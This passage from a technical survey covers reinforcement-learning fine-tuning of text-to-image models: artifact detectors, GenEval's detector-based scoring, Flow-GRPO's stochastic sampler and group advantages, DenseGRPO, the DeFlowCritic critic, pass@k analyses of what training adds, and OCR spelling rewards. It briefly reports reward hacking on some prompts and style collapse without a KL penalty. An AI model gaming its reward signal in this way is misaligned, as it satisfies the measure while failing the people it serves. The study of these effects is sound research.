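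Training FLUX on HPSv2 instead left artifacts in 80.7% of images, which again shows how little a whole-image preference score helps with local faults. The detector's accuracy was equally important. A version trained only on the older, unbalanced type of data penalized nearly every face and limb, and the generator's images turned into blur.

Wang, Zhang and Zhang used their detector to label generated images by type of error. They fine-tuned SDXL with these labels in the captions, then steered sampling away from those labels. This reduced errors in human figures, but the detector was much better at finding the faults of weaker generators. On a scale of 0 to 100, its precision score for bad hands was 80 on SDXL's images and 48 on DALL-E 3's. A detector may therefore need new labels as generators improve. *ArtifactLens* (2026) adapts vision-language models with only hundreds of labels, using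 separate specialists for errors such as deformed hands and missing legs. It proposes using such detectors as rewards.

### Repairing hands after generation

Another approach repairs the generator's images without changing the generator. *HandRefiner* (Lu, Xu et al., 2024) fits a three-dimensional model of a normal hand to each malformed one, then uses the fitted shape to guide an inpainting model that redraws only the hand. In a study with 50 participants, 70 of 100 repaired images won a majority of votes for having more realistic hands.

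HandRefiner's repair adds computation to every image, whereas ASAP adds none after training. A version of the repair that adjusts the strength of the guidance takes over 3.5 times as much computation as the standard one. HandRefiner can fix a hand without changing the rest of the picture, but it has trouble with intertwined fingers and very small hands, and it does not correct a third arm or a distorted face. ASAP covers the whole body, but people still found errors in about a quarter of its FLUX images.

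## Objects, counts and positions scored by a detector

An object detector can count dogs and work out whether a cup is to the left of a plate, though it cannot judge a malformed hand. This is enough to check images against many short prompts without a human rater, and it takes little enough compute to run on every image a model makes during training. Liu and colleagues used this check in *Flow-GRPO* to raise the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on such prompts from 63% to 95%.

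### How GenEval checks an image

The check comes from a benchmark that Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, built to compare models, not to train them. A script fills templates at random with the names of 80 everyday objects, ten colours, four positions and the numbers two to four. The 553 prompts test six skills:

| Skill | Example prompt | Condition for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| One object | A photo of a bench | The detector finds a bench |
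| Two objects | A photo of a book and a laptop | The detector finds both |
| Counting | A photo of four dogs | The detector finds exactly four dogs |
| Colour | A photo of a red bicycle | The bicycle is red |
| Position | A photo of a dog left of a bench | The dog is far enough to the left |
| Colours matched to objects | A photo of a red cup and a blue bowl | Each object has its own colour |

The detector, Mask2Former, learned to outline the same 80 kinds of object in photographs. It gives each object a confidence score between 0 and 1, and GenEval ignores objects that score below 0.3. For counting, GenEval raises the cut-off to 0.9, because the detector tends to find too many objects when several of the same kind appear together. The stricter cut-off raised agreement with human counts from 0.37 to 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

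To check a colour, the program crops the image to the object and paints everything outside its outline grey. CLIP then picks the best match from the ten colours. Grey is not one of them, partly because people could mistake a grey object for a black or white one.

For position, the program compares the centres of the boxes around the two objects. Object B is to the right of object A if:

x_B > x_A + 0.1 × (w_A + w_B)

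Here x is the horizontal position of the centre and w is the width of the box. If both objects are 200 pixels wide, their centres must be more than 40 pixels apart. This margin keeps the program from assigning a direction to two objects that overlap.

An image passes only if it meets every condition in the prompt. GenEval scores four images per prompt, averages the results within each skill, then averages the six skills equally. Extra objects fail an image only on counting prompts, so an image with three books and two laptops passes the prompt for a book and a laptop. The program's judgments matched people's 83% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 88% of the time. In 2023, the best model that Ghosh and colleagues tested scored 61% overall, and no model they tested scored above 15% for position.

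### Replacing the human rater

In the human study that Ghosh and colleagues used to check GenEval, 6,000 sets of answers cost $3,600, or 60 cents each. A Flow-GRPO run takes about 5,600 training steps, according to *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, and makes 24 images for each prompt. Even with one prompt per step, people would have to judge 134,400 images, which would cost about $80,000 at the same rate. Training would also have to stop at every step until the answers arrived.

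A program avoids both problems, which makes online training practical at this scale. In online training, the model learns from images it has just made, so the judgments reflect its current mistakes. Reward-weighted training and DPO can instead use a fixed set of images, but those show the mistakes of an older model.

Researchers had already tried online training with rewards from a network trained on human judgments. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced DDPO, which treats denoising as a series of decisions because the probability of each random denoising step is easy to calculate, while that of a finished image is too hard. DDPO uses a policy gradient to make the steps that led to high-reward images more probable.

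*DPOK*, by Fan and colleagues, took a similar approach in the same year and added a KL penalty. Its reward was ImageReward, the general preference model, and its main experiments trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one prompt at a time. The four prompts were for a green rabbit, a cat with a dog, four wolves in a park and a dog on the moon. Each run used 20,000 images.

Eight people compared DPOK's images with those from reward-weighted training on the same number of images, and on average they preferred DPOK's for both faithfulness and quality. In the published examples, the trained model added missing wolves. Fan and colleagues also trained on many prompts at once. With 104 prompts, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.22 to 0.55, and with 183 it rose from 0.13 to 0.58. They noted that this training took longer and needed more tuning.

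However, ImageReward scores overall preference and has no explicit rule about the number of wolves, whereas GenEval's detector counts objects directly.

### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

Flow-GRPO applies GRPO, a method from language-model training, to flow-matching models. It treats image generation as a sequence of decisions. In each one, the model uses the prompt, the time t and the unfinished image to produce the next, less noisy image. The reward is given only at the end, when the detector checks the finished image.

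This description does not fit the usual deterministic sampler, in which each picture leads to exactly one next picture. The model cannot try alternatives, and there is no convenient probability for training to raise or lower. Liu and colleagues therefore add fresh noise at every step:

next picture = current picture − h × [v + (σ² / 2t) × n] + σ × √h × ε

Here h is the step size, v is the predicted direction from image to noise, n is the model's estimate of the noise in the picture, and ε is the fresh noise. If σ is 0, this is the ordinary deterministic step. Otherwise, the term with n removes extra old noise to compensate for the fresh noise. Liu and colleagues prove that, with this correction, the pictures at each noise level have the same distribution as with deterministic steps. With 40 steps, images from the random and deterministic samplers looked equally good.

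The amount of fresh noise falls as the picture becomes clearer:

σ = a × √(t / (1 − t)), with a = 0.7

This gives a σ of 2.1 at t = 0.9, when the image is mostly noise, and 0.23 at t = 0.1. In tests on writing text in images, setting a to 0.1 slowed learning because the images differed too little. Raising a from 0.7 to 1.0 didn't help further, and much larger values ruined the images, so every reward was zero.

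Because ε follows a bell curve, the next picture also follows one, centred on the model's prediction. GRPO needs the probability of each step, which is then easy to calculate.

### Rewards and group advantages

GenEval's pass-or-fail verdict would give the same zero to an image of three dogs and an image of none. For training, Liu and colleagues replaced it with partial credit. The reward for a counting prompt is:

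r = 1 − |made − asked| / asked

An image with the exact number of objects requested gets a reward of 1, and one with far too many gets a negative reward. For example, nine dogs get −0.25 when the prompt asks for four. For colours and positions, an image gets part of the reward if the number of objects is right and the rest if the colour or position is also right. This reward is stricter than the benchmark about surplus objects, since an image of three books no longer satisfies a prompt for one.

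GRPO then standardises each reward within its group, as Group Preference Optimization does:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Flow-GRPO uses groups of 24 images, but a group of four shows how this works. Suppose the prompt is "four dogs" and the images show four, three, six and two dogs. The mean reward is 0.69 and the standard deviation is 0.21.

| Dogs in the image | Reward | Advantage |
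|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 0.50 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.9 |

Training makes the steps behind the first two images more probable and those behind the last two less probable. The image of three dogs is among those made more probable, even though it is wrong, because its reward is above this group's average. Later in training, a group might contain three images with four dogs and one with three. The image of three dogs still gets a reward of 0.75, but its advantage is now −1.7. As the model improves, an image therefore needs a higher reward to get a positive advantage, even though the way rewards are calculated stays the same.

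If all the images in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Partial credit makes this less common. If the prompt asks for four dogs and the images show three, three, six and two, pass-or-fail rewards would all be zero, but partial credit gives the images with three dogs the highest reward.

GRPO also saves memory by using the group's mean reward as its estimate of the expected reward. PPO, an older method, commonly trains a second network to make that estimate.

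### Clipping and the KL penalty

After scoring a group, the training program updates the model. For each denoising step, it calculates a ratio:

ratio = probability of the step under the current model / probability under the model that made the image

The ratio starts at 1 and changes as the model learns. The objective for the step is:

min(ratio × advantage, clipped ratio × advantage) − β × KL divergence

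Clipping holds the ratio within a narrow range around 1, which prevents one group of images from changing the model too much. With an illustrative range of 0.9 to 1.1, the correct image in the example contributes 1.5 at the start and 1.65 when its ratio reaches 1.1, and any further rise adds nothing. For an image with an advantage of −0.9, lowering the ratio below 0.9 brings no further benefit.

The last term is the KL penalty, weighted by β. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.04 for GenEval and trained a rank-32 LoRA adapter on 24 GPUs.

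Generating images takes up much of the training time, so Flow-GRPO uses 10 denoising steps in training and the usual 40 when the finished model is used. Images made in 10 steps have blurred details and colours that drift, but the rewards can still distinguish better images from worse ones. In tests without the KL penalty, using 10 steps instead of 40 made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. Cutting the steps to five did not consistently save more time and sometimes slowed learning.

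### Results on GenEval

Liu and colleagues made the training prompts with GenEval's own scripts and removed every test prompt, including versions that only swapped the order of the objects. They included more prompts for skills the base model did badly on. The table shows each skill's share of the prompts and the accuracy before and after training. It also includes GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model that can also generate images, for comparison.

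| Skill | Share of training prompts | Base model | After Flow-GRPO | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 41% | 24% | 99% | 75% |
| Counting | 29% | 50% | 95% | 85% |
| Colours matched to objects | 18% | 52% | 86% | 61% |
| Colour | 6% | 81% | 92% | 92% |
| Two objects | 6% | 78% | 99% | 92% |
| One object | 0% | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| Overall | | 63% | 95% | 84% |

Position improved most, though it also started lowest and received the most training. Training may also have added more to the model's existing ability on position than on any other skill, since *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* found that, on four of the six skills, the base model could already solve almost every prompt within 32 attempts.

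Some of what the model learned applies to objects outside its training. In a separate run, Liu and colleagues trained on 60 kinds of object and tested on the other 20. Accuracy rose from 26% to 84% for position and from 53% to 86% for counting. A model trained on two to four objects also improved when the prompt asked for five or six, but its accuracy reached only 48%, up from 13%. *Same Layout, Different Count* found that the improvement fades quickly at larger numbers.

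The training reward and the GenEval score come from the same detector, so some of the gain could reflect quirks of that detector. T2I-CompBench++, which has different objects and relations, is a useful check. Training raised the model's score there from 28.5 to 54.5 for position in the picture, from 59.3 to 67.5 for number and from 79.9 to 83.8 for colour, while texture fell slightly from 73.4 to 72.4. These gains are smaller than on GenEval, but the near-doubling for position is hard to explain as a quirk of one detector.

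A model can evidently become almost perfect at placing two objects and still fail at scenes that combine several requirements. *Dense Latent Reward Alignment for Text-to-Image Flow Matching Models* (Khan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Flow-GRPO raised the score on GenEval 2 only from 18.1 to 23.4.

### Image quality with and without the penalty

A detector's score does not reflect an ugly background, so Liu and colleagues also measured image quality on DrawBench, a set of varied prompts. DeQA scores blur, damaged texture and similar faults, and the aesthetic score predicts how attractive people would find an image. Higher scores are better on both, as they are on ImageReward and PickScore.

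| Model | GenEval | Aesthetic score | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63% | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | 95% | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 |
| Flow-GRPO without KL penalty | 95% | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 |

The models trained with and without the penalty reached the same accuracy, so GenEval scores alone would not have shown the difference between them. Quality hardly changed with the penalty, but every quality measure fell without it, and the DeQA score dropped by almost a third.

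When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore instead of the detector, the penalty also kept the images varied. Without it, image quality held up, but the model settled on a single style and different seeds gave nearly identical pictures.

Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty does more than stopping training early would. A model trained with the penalty eventually reached the same reward as one trained without it and kept its image quality, although training took longer. They still saw occasional reward hacking on certain prompts. All these measurements come from programs, and the images may have faults that the programs miss.

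### Comparison with other training rules

The gain could have come from the detector alone, whatever the training rule. To test this, Liu and colleagues gave the same kind of reward to three other methods and kept the group size the same:

- Supervised fine-tuning trained on the best image in each group.
- Reward-weighted training used every image, with more weight on those with higher rewards.
- DPO used the best image as the winner and the worst as the loser.

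Each method had a version that trained only on images from the base model and an online version that switched to images from its latest model every 40 steps. Flow-GRPO beat all of them, both on GenEval and when the reward was PickScore. Online DPO came second and beat DPO trained on the base model's images, which suggests that newly generated images help. DPO and supervised fine-tuning improved during training, but reward-weighted training did not.

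The paper shows these results only as curves, without exact margins. The order is plausible because supervised fine-tuning and DPO discard most of each group, and reward-weighted training still moves the model towards bad images, though less strongly than towards good ones. Flow-GRPO learns from all 24 images and moves the model away from those below average. Liu and colleagues searched for a good setting of DPO's main parameter, so poor tuning probably does not explain its weaker result.

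### Credit for each denoising step

Flow-GRPO assigns every denoising step the same advantage, computed from the finished image. If an early step put the fourth dog in place and a later step blurred its face, both steps get the same credit. Liang and colleagues had already criticized Diffusion-DPO for the same problem.

Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DenseGRPO*, estimate what each step contributed. They take the unfinished pictures before and after the step, complete both with the deterministic sampler, and score the two finished images:

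step reward = reward after the step − reward before it

Suppose the picture before a step would lead to an image of three dogs, and the picture after it to an image of four. The counting rule gives the step a reward of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. GRPO compares this reward with those of the other images in the group at the same step.

The step rewards also showed that nearly every image lost reward at some steps near the end of denoising, which suggests that the random sampler was adding too much noise there. DenseGRPO therefore sets the noise separately for each step, raising it while gains and losses in reward are roughly balanced and lowering it when they are not.

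GenEval accuracy rose from Flow-GRPO's 95% to 97%, but DeQA fell from 4.01 to 3.83. Because GenEval accuracy was already close to 100%, the benefit is easier to see when PickScore is the reward. PickScore rose from 23.31 to 24.64, but DeQA fell again.

The method also needs more computation because it completes many unfinished pictures. Twenty training steps took 19 GPU hours, compared with 11 when Deng and colleagues completed each picture in a single rough step. That shortcut gave worse results than Flow-GRPO, so the step rewards help only if they are accurate.

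Another approach branches several images off from the same unfinished picture, so any difference in their final rewards must come from the steps after the branch. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* lists several methods of this kind. One of them, TempFlow-GRPO, also reached 97% on GenEval. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* reports that it trained for 3,800 steps, about two-thirds as many as Flow-GRPO.

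### A critic for unfinished pictures

Khan and colleagues train a network, DeFlowCritic, to score unfinished images so that they don't have to complete and decode every one. Its training data contains 5,007 images from GPT-Image-1.5, a commercial generator. The researchers checked the images by hand and removed 25–30% of the original set for errors, visible defects or poor style.

Each image has one correct prompt and four to seven wrong ones, with a score for how much of the wrong prompt still fits:

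| Error in the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Count wrong by one, or one of two colours wrong | 0.75 |
| Count wrong by two, both colours wrong, or wrong position | 0.5 |
| Count wrong by three, or one of two objects replaced | 0.25 |
| Every object replaced | 0 |

The rules supply all the scores, so nobody has to rate the 30,316 wrong prompts. The critic is a copy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a LoRA adapter and a small scoring network. Because a generator already works with noisy pictures, the critic has an advantage over an ordinary vision-language model. On new pictures at about t = 0.6, the critic ranked the correct prompt first 97% of the time, compared with 85% for a vision-language model trained on the same data. At about t = 0.78, the figures were 91% and 67%.

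During GRPO training, the critic scores the picture at each step. If the picture is too noisy, the program first runs a few deterministic steps to bring it to t = 0.6. Khan and colleagues compared this method with several versions of Flow-GRPO. The fast versions save time by leaving out guidance and the KL penalty.

| Training of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval 2 | T2I-CompBench++ | HPSv3 on GenEval 2 prompts | Training time |
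|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 18.1 | 52.4 | 6.66 | – |
| Flow-GRPO | 23.4 | 59.4 | 7.13 | 1 |
| Fast Flow-GRPO | 22.7 | 58.6 | 4.45 | 0.1 |
| Fast Flow-GRPO with an added reward for beauty | 12.5 | 55.2 | 6.89 | 0.12 |
| Fast Flow-GRPO with DeFlowCritic | 21.4 | 59.4 | 8.07 | 0.1 |

The critic mainly helped image quality, which fell sharply in fast Flow-GRPO without it. It did not make the model more accurate than the detector did, and it does not explain most of the time saved, since fast Flow-GRPO is just as quick without it. Adding a reward for beauty also restored much of the quality, but lowered the GenEval 2 score below the base model's. Khan and colleagues did not repeat the runs, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

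Quality improved even though none of the critic's training labels concern quality. When Khan and colleagues gave the critic only images that matched their prompts, it scored the GPT-Image-1.5 images at 0.97 on average and the base model's at 0.82. The critic had apparently learned to favour images that resemble its training examples, so its score measures more than correctness.

The critic can also select images without further training of the generator. Khan and colleagues had the base model start eight images for each prompt, stop at t = 0.6, and finish only the one the critic scored highest. This method scored 24.1 on GenEval 2, compared with 21.4 for the model trained with the critic. It requires 444 passes through the network for each finished image instead of 80.

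## What reinforcement learning added, skill by skill

Liu and colleagues used Flow-GRPO to raise Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 63% to 95%. The model may have learned to draw new scenes, or it may only draw more reliably the scenes it could already draw from some random seeds. Zhang and Liu (2026) tested both explanations on the public Flow-GRPO model in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*. They found that the model mainly became more consistent at counting, but gained an ability to place objects that the base model rarely showed.

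Researchers had already debated this question for language models. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that trained models solve more problems than their base models when each gets one attempt, but fewer when each gets many. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) also found that training mostly makes models more reliable at steps they could already take. Zhang and Liu point out that this debate has relied on scores for whole benchmarks, which can mix skills that behave differently.

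### Measuring what the base model could already draw

Their main measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k images is correct. Making just k images per prompt would give a noisy result, so they used a steadier estimate from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. It requires n images, of which m are correct:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

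C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k images from n, so the fraction is the share of choices that contain no correct image. Suppose one of four images is correct and k is 2. Three of the six possible pairs contain no correct image, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. If 4 of 32 images are correct, pass@1 is 0.125 and pass@8 is 0.70.

Zhang and Liu then ask how many images from the base model it takes to match one image from the trained model. They call a gain "sharpening" if 32 or fewer are enough and training raises pass@32 by no more than 0.02, meaning that the trained model succeeds more often on prompts the base model could already solve. They call a gain "unlocking" if 32 images are not enough, and "mixed" otherwise.

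The test used GenEval's 553 official prompts, none of which appears in Flow-GRPO's training data. Each model made 32 images per prompt, using the same 32 seeds. Sampling was deterministic, so a model's images for a given prompt differed only in their seed. To pass, an image had to show exactly the requested number of every object, in the right colours and positions. The pass rate under this rule was 51% before training and 91% after, compared with 64% and 94% for the same images under GenEval's own, looser rule.

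| Skill | Base model, one image | Base model, 32 images | Trained model, one image | Trained model, 32 images | Base images needed to match one trained image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 84% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 4 |
| Two objects | 50% | 99% | 95% | 99% | 10 |
| Counting | 55% | 99% | 94% | 100% | 8 |
| Colour | 71% | 96% | 89% | 97% | 5 |
| Position | 16% | 69% | 94% | 100% | More than 128 |
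| Colours matched to objects | 37% | 90% | 79% | 98% | 8 |
| All prompts | 51% | 92% | 91% | 99% | 31 |

Five of the six skills need between 4 and 10 base images, and position needs more than 128, so the overall figure of 31 does not describe any single skill.

### Counting sharpened and position unlocked

The first four skills in the table, including counting, are all classed as sharpened. However, the base model had already solved 347 of their 353 prompts within 32 attempts, which left only six for training to unlock. The result shows how many attempts training saves on these skills, but it doesn't rule out that training could add a new ability to count.

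For position, by contrast, the base model did worse with 128 images per prompt than the trained model did with one. Zhang and Liu found at least one correct image among the base model's 128 for 89% of the position prompts, while the trained model's single image was correct for 94%. For "a cup left of an umbrella", the base model failed on all of its first 32 seeds and succeeded on 4 of 128 seeds overall, while the trained model succeeded on all 32.

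The base model failed on all 32 seeds for 31 of the 100 position prompts. In a larger sample for these prompts, it drew both objects in 28% of its images and arranged them correctly in 5% of those. For "a dog right of a tie", it usually drew a dog wearing a tie. After training, the model arranged the objects correctly in 98% of the images that showed both.

Zhang and Liu give most weight to a comparison of each prompt's success rate before and after training:

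| Correct base images out of 32 | Position prompts, after training | All other prompts, after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 31% |
| 1–2 | 91% | 44% |
| 3–8 | 97% | 82% |
| 9–16 | 95% | 93% |
| 17–32 | 100% | 97% |

On the other skills, prompts that were harder for the base model stayed harder after training. On position, the base model's success rate on a prompt made almost no difference to the success rate after training, which is hard to explain if training only made rare successes more common.

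For matching colours to objects, training produced a mixture of sharpening and unlocking. Generating eight images with the base model matches generating one with the trained model, but training also raised pass@32 from 90% to 98%. After training, nine of the ten prompts that the base model had never solved succeeded at least once, though the average success rate on the ten was only 24%. Under GenEval's official rule, this skill counts as sharpened, since six of the ten prompts had failed only because of extra objects. The same study also found a mixture for writing text in images.

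### Why one training run could do both

In their explanation, Zhang and Liu distinguish between what the model can learn from one prompt and what it can learn across many. Within a prompt, GRPO can only re-weight the outcomes that appear in its group of images. The network also cannot search more widely, because Flow-GRPO fixes the amount of fresh noise at each step.

For position prompts, an image with both objects in the right arrangement gets a reward of 1, and one with both in the wrong arrangement gets 0.75. If an object is missing or doubled, the reward falls to a third or less. If no image in a group has the right arrangement, the model can therefore learn from that group to draw both objects, but not where to put them. If a training prompt were as hard as "a cup left of an umbrella", which has a success rate of about 3%, a group of 24 images would contain no correct one 47% of the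 time.

The model uses the same weights for every prompt. If it tends to ignore the word "left" in many scenes, learning from a success in one scene can change weights that affect the others. Training can then repair the fault even for prompts that never produced a correct image. According to Zhang and Liu, this requires a fault that many prompts share, some successes to learn from, and enough such prompts in the training data. Position met all three conditions. The base model got 16% of the position images right, and position made up 41% of the training prompts.

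For the prompt "a purple bear", the base model drew a purple toy in all 128 images, and the detector rejected them because it classified the toy as a teddy bear. Learning to draw other animals in other colours does not fix this, and the KL penalty discourages the model from drawing the phrase differently. The Flow-GRPO model still failed on all 32 seeds. A person might well accept a purple toy bear, so the failure is partly due to the detector treating teddy bears and bears as separate classes.

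Zhang and Liu did not measure whether updates from different prompts really push the weights in the same direction. They tested the explanation only through its predictions. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, offers an independent check with the same model and 398 new prompts, many of them harder than GenEval's. In an idealised case with a pass-or-fail reward r and a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible model would multiply the odds of a correct image by the same factor on every prompt:

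new odds = e^(1/β) × old odds

Bhatnagar estimated an average factor of about six. Applied to every prompt, that factor would raise a 10% success rate to 40% and a 50% rate to 86%. The real gains varied between prompts by much more than chance would explain, and they were larger where the base model was weaker. With a uniform factor, the expected overall accuracy was 61.5%, but the trained model reached 68.0%. This is only a rough check because real training differs from the idealised case in several ways, but it also suggests that training did more than re-weight every prompt's outcomes by the same factor.

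In another experiment, Bhatnagar had the base model and the trained model each generate part of the same image, using 33 prompts on which training had helped a lot. When the trained model ran the first 8 of 40 denoising steps and the base model ran the rest, 89% of the gain remained. When they switched places, 30% remained. Early steps settle the layout, so on these prompts training seems to have mainly changed how the model arranges a scene.

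### Training without the KL penalty

If the KL penalty keeps the purple bear a toy, removing it should change the picture. Liu and colleagues had also released a model trained without the penalty. Zhang and Liu found that, for the purple bear, this model drew an animal that satisfied the detector on all 32 seeds. For "a brown orange", successes rose from 0 to 31 because the model now drew a dried slice of orange. Five of the six skills kept their labels, and colour changed from "sharpened" to "mixed".

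Despite these gains, the model trained without the penalty gave every image the same pale background and produced almost identical compositions from different seeds. It did worse than the base model by more than 10 percentage points on ten prompts, while the model trained with the penalty did so on one. For "a cow and a horse", the base model succeeded on 9 of 32 seeds, the model with the penalty on 30 and the model without it on 3. These differences don't show in the two trained models' overall accuracies, which were 91% and 92%.

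The averages did differ on Bhatnagar's prompts, at 58.1% for the model without the penalty and 68.5% for the model with it. Most of the gap came from prompts that did not ask for a position. Bhatnagar warns that the two training runs may have differed in other ways, such as length, so the penalty may not explain the whole gap.

### Less variety between seeds

Zhang and Liu also predicted a loss of variety, because training leads more seeds to the few kinds of image that succeeded. To measure variety, they used DINOv2, a network that converts an image into a list of numbers, and calculated the average distance between the lists for eight images from the same prompt. Over 200 prompts, this distance fell from 0.36 to 0.24, even though this model had been trained with the KL penalty.

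Among correct images alone, the distance fell from 0.34 to 0.24. The largest fall was for position, from 0.39 to 0.22. The trained model tends to draw the two objects apart on a plain background, in nearly the same composition each time. Part of the overall fall could be harmless, because training removes wrong images, which vary in many ways.

Bhatnagar found a similar loss of diversity by estimating how many clearly different images a set contains. For 32 images from one prompt, the estimate fell from 4.9 to 3.1. Liu and colleagues had reported very little loss when they used the penalty. These measurements suggest that the penalty prevents the collapse onto one composition but still allows a substantial loss of diversity.

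### Sharpening came first

The public models are final checkpoints, so Zhang and Liu trained their own LoRA adapters on a single GPU to see what happens during training. Their training prompts used 60 of GenEval's 80 kinds of object and left out the other 20.

The first run covered all the skills and used 14,000 images. It began to sharpen the model, including on prompts about held-out objects, where accuracy rose from 46% to 53%. For every skill, the gain was no larger than the gain from giving the base model one extra attempt. Prompts the base model had never solved reached an average success rate of only 2%.

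The second run trained only on position prompts. In the table, "unsolved" prompts are those for which all 32 base images had failed.

| Images used in training | Practised objects: all prompts | Practised objects: unsolved prompts | Held-out objects: all prompts | Held-out objects: unsolved prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| 26,000 | 24% | 3% | 25% | 4% |
| 44,000 | 30% | 14% | 25% | 6% |
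| 64,000 | 40% | 23% | 31% | 9% |
| 78,000 | 53% | 45% | 40% | 14% |
| 95,000 | 54% | 41% | 42% | 13% |

After 26,000 images, the model had improved about equally on both groups, but its success rate on the unsolved prompts was still only 3–4%. That rate then rose, mainly on prompts for which the model had practised both objects, so the model apparently did not learn "left of" as a general rule that applied to everything at once. Practising the exact prompt made no difference. After 78,000 images, accuracy was 53% both on training prompts and on new prompts about the same objects.

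Zhang and Liu ran each experiment only once, and the table has just 13 unsolved prompts for practised objects and 17 for held-out ones. They do not know why progress stalled after 78,000 images. The public Flow-GRPO model reached 78% on the same 17 prompts, but it was trained on all 80 kinds of object, so we cannot tell from its score whether longer training would close the gap.

### Choosing among several images instead

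Instead of training a model, a user can generate several images with the base model and keep the best. Zhang and Liu calculated how much of the gain from training this would recover if the detector chose the image. With eight images, it would recover about 90% of the gain on skills other than position, but only 41% on position. With 32 images, it would recover 97% and 63%. Selection may be enough for a user who mainly needs correct counts or colours, but position benefits much more from training.

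These figures depend on one detector, which supplied the training reward, chose the images and graded them. Zhang and Liu used no human raters and studied only one base model and one algorithm. Bhatnagar's study partly fills this gap, because three people other than Bhatnagar labelled the images. For prompts that didn't specify a position, a person found a correct image among the first three base images 76.2% of the time, and a single image from the trained model was correct 75.9% of the time. For prompts that specified a position, a person found a correct image among eight base images 51.9% of the time, while a single image from the trained model was correct 92.4% of the time. The comparison may favour the base model somewhat, since one person looked through all its images for a prompt in sequence, but the difference between the two kinds of prompt is very large.

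A service cannot ask a person to look through every batch, so Bhatnagar had a vision-language model choose from 16 base images, and people judged the chosen image. In two rounds, on prompts without a position, the chosen image was correct about 2 percentage points more often than the trained model's image, a difference that could be chance. On position prompts, it was correct 37 and 39 points less often. When a prompt asked for two different counts, such as three books and four bottles, the chosen base image was correct 36.7% of the time and the trained model's only 18.3%. This may be because the training prompts had asked for a count of only one kind of object.

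Generating 16 images and selecting one took 28.7 seconds per prompt on one GPU, while generating one image with the trained model took 1.75 seconds. Assuming training takes 2,000 GPU hours, Bhatnagar estimated that the trained model uses less GPU time in total after about 267,000 prompts. FLUX.1 [dev] showed a similar pattern, and most of the trained model's advantage was on position prompts, though only programs judged those images.

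Whether training counts as having unlocked a prompt depends on how many images the models are allowed to generate. With up to 128 images per prompt, Bhatnagar's trained model solved 20 prompts that the base model did not, and failed 3 that the base model solved. When the base model was given 1,024 images for each of those 20 prompts, it solved half of them. Most of the prompts it still failed combined a position with unusual colours, such as "a green laptop left of a pink pizza".

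Training can also make the best of a large batch worse. Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, tested the public Flow-GRPO model on the harder GenEval 2 benchmark. With one image per prompt, it scored 23.5% and the base model scored 18.0%. When the grading program chose the best of 128 images, the trained model scored 66.6% and the base model scored 68.5%. A model trained with Wang and Ying's own method, which rewards the best images in a group more heavily, scored 22.9% with one image and 70.0% with the best of 128. So at least on this benchmark, training can improve a model's typical images without making its best ones worse.

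## Legible text in images

A sign that should read "OPEN LATE" has one correct spelling, so a program can grade it, just as an object detector can check the number of objects in an image. Optical character recognition (OCR) software converts the letters in the image into text, and a short formula compares that text with the words in the prompt. Training on this score has greatly improved spelling. But the score misses some errors, partly because OCR software is designed to recognize words even when the lettering is imperfect.

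### Why spelling is hard

According to *TextPecker* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the usual explanation for garbled text in images is that the text encoder loses information about spelling. Encoders commonly split a prompt into words or fragments of words, so the numbers that reach the image generator may contain little information about individual letters. Some developers use encoders such as ByT5, which skip this splitting. Others give the generator a picture of the correct letters to fit into the scene.

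Training data is another cause. Chinese has more than 8,000 characters, each an arrangement of strokes, and no collection of images includes every character often. In *GlyphPrinter*, Shuai, Li and colleagues (2026) blame this limited coverage for missing and extra strokes in complex characters. They also found that very small characters come out less accurately, which they attribute to the network that compresses images.

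### From a spelling mistake to a reward

For the text task in *Flow-GRPO*, Liu and colleagues took their reward from the technical report for Seedream 2.0, a Chinese-English image generator:

r = max(1 − edits / length, 0)

The number of edits is the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the text in the image into the requested text. The length is the number of characters in the requested text. If the prompt asks for "OPEN LATE" and the sign reads "OPEN LATTE", one edit in nine characters gives a reward of 1 − 1/9 ≈ 0.89.

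*What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* explains that the code Liu and colleagues released is more lenient, because it ignores capitalization and spaces and gives the full reward if the requested string appears anywhere inside a longer text. The table applies both versions to the same sign.

| Text that the software finds | Reward by the formula | Reward by the released code |
|---|---|---|
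| OPEN LATE | 1 | 1 |
| OPEN LATTE | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| OPEN | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| OPEN LATE OPEN LATE | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing readable | 0 | 0 |

As in counting, partial credit lets GRPO learn from a group in which no image is perfect.

### How much spelling improved

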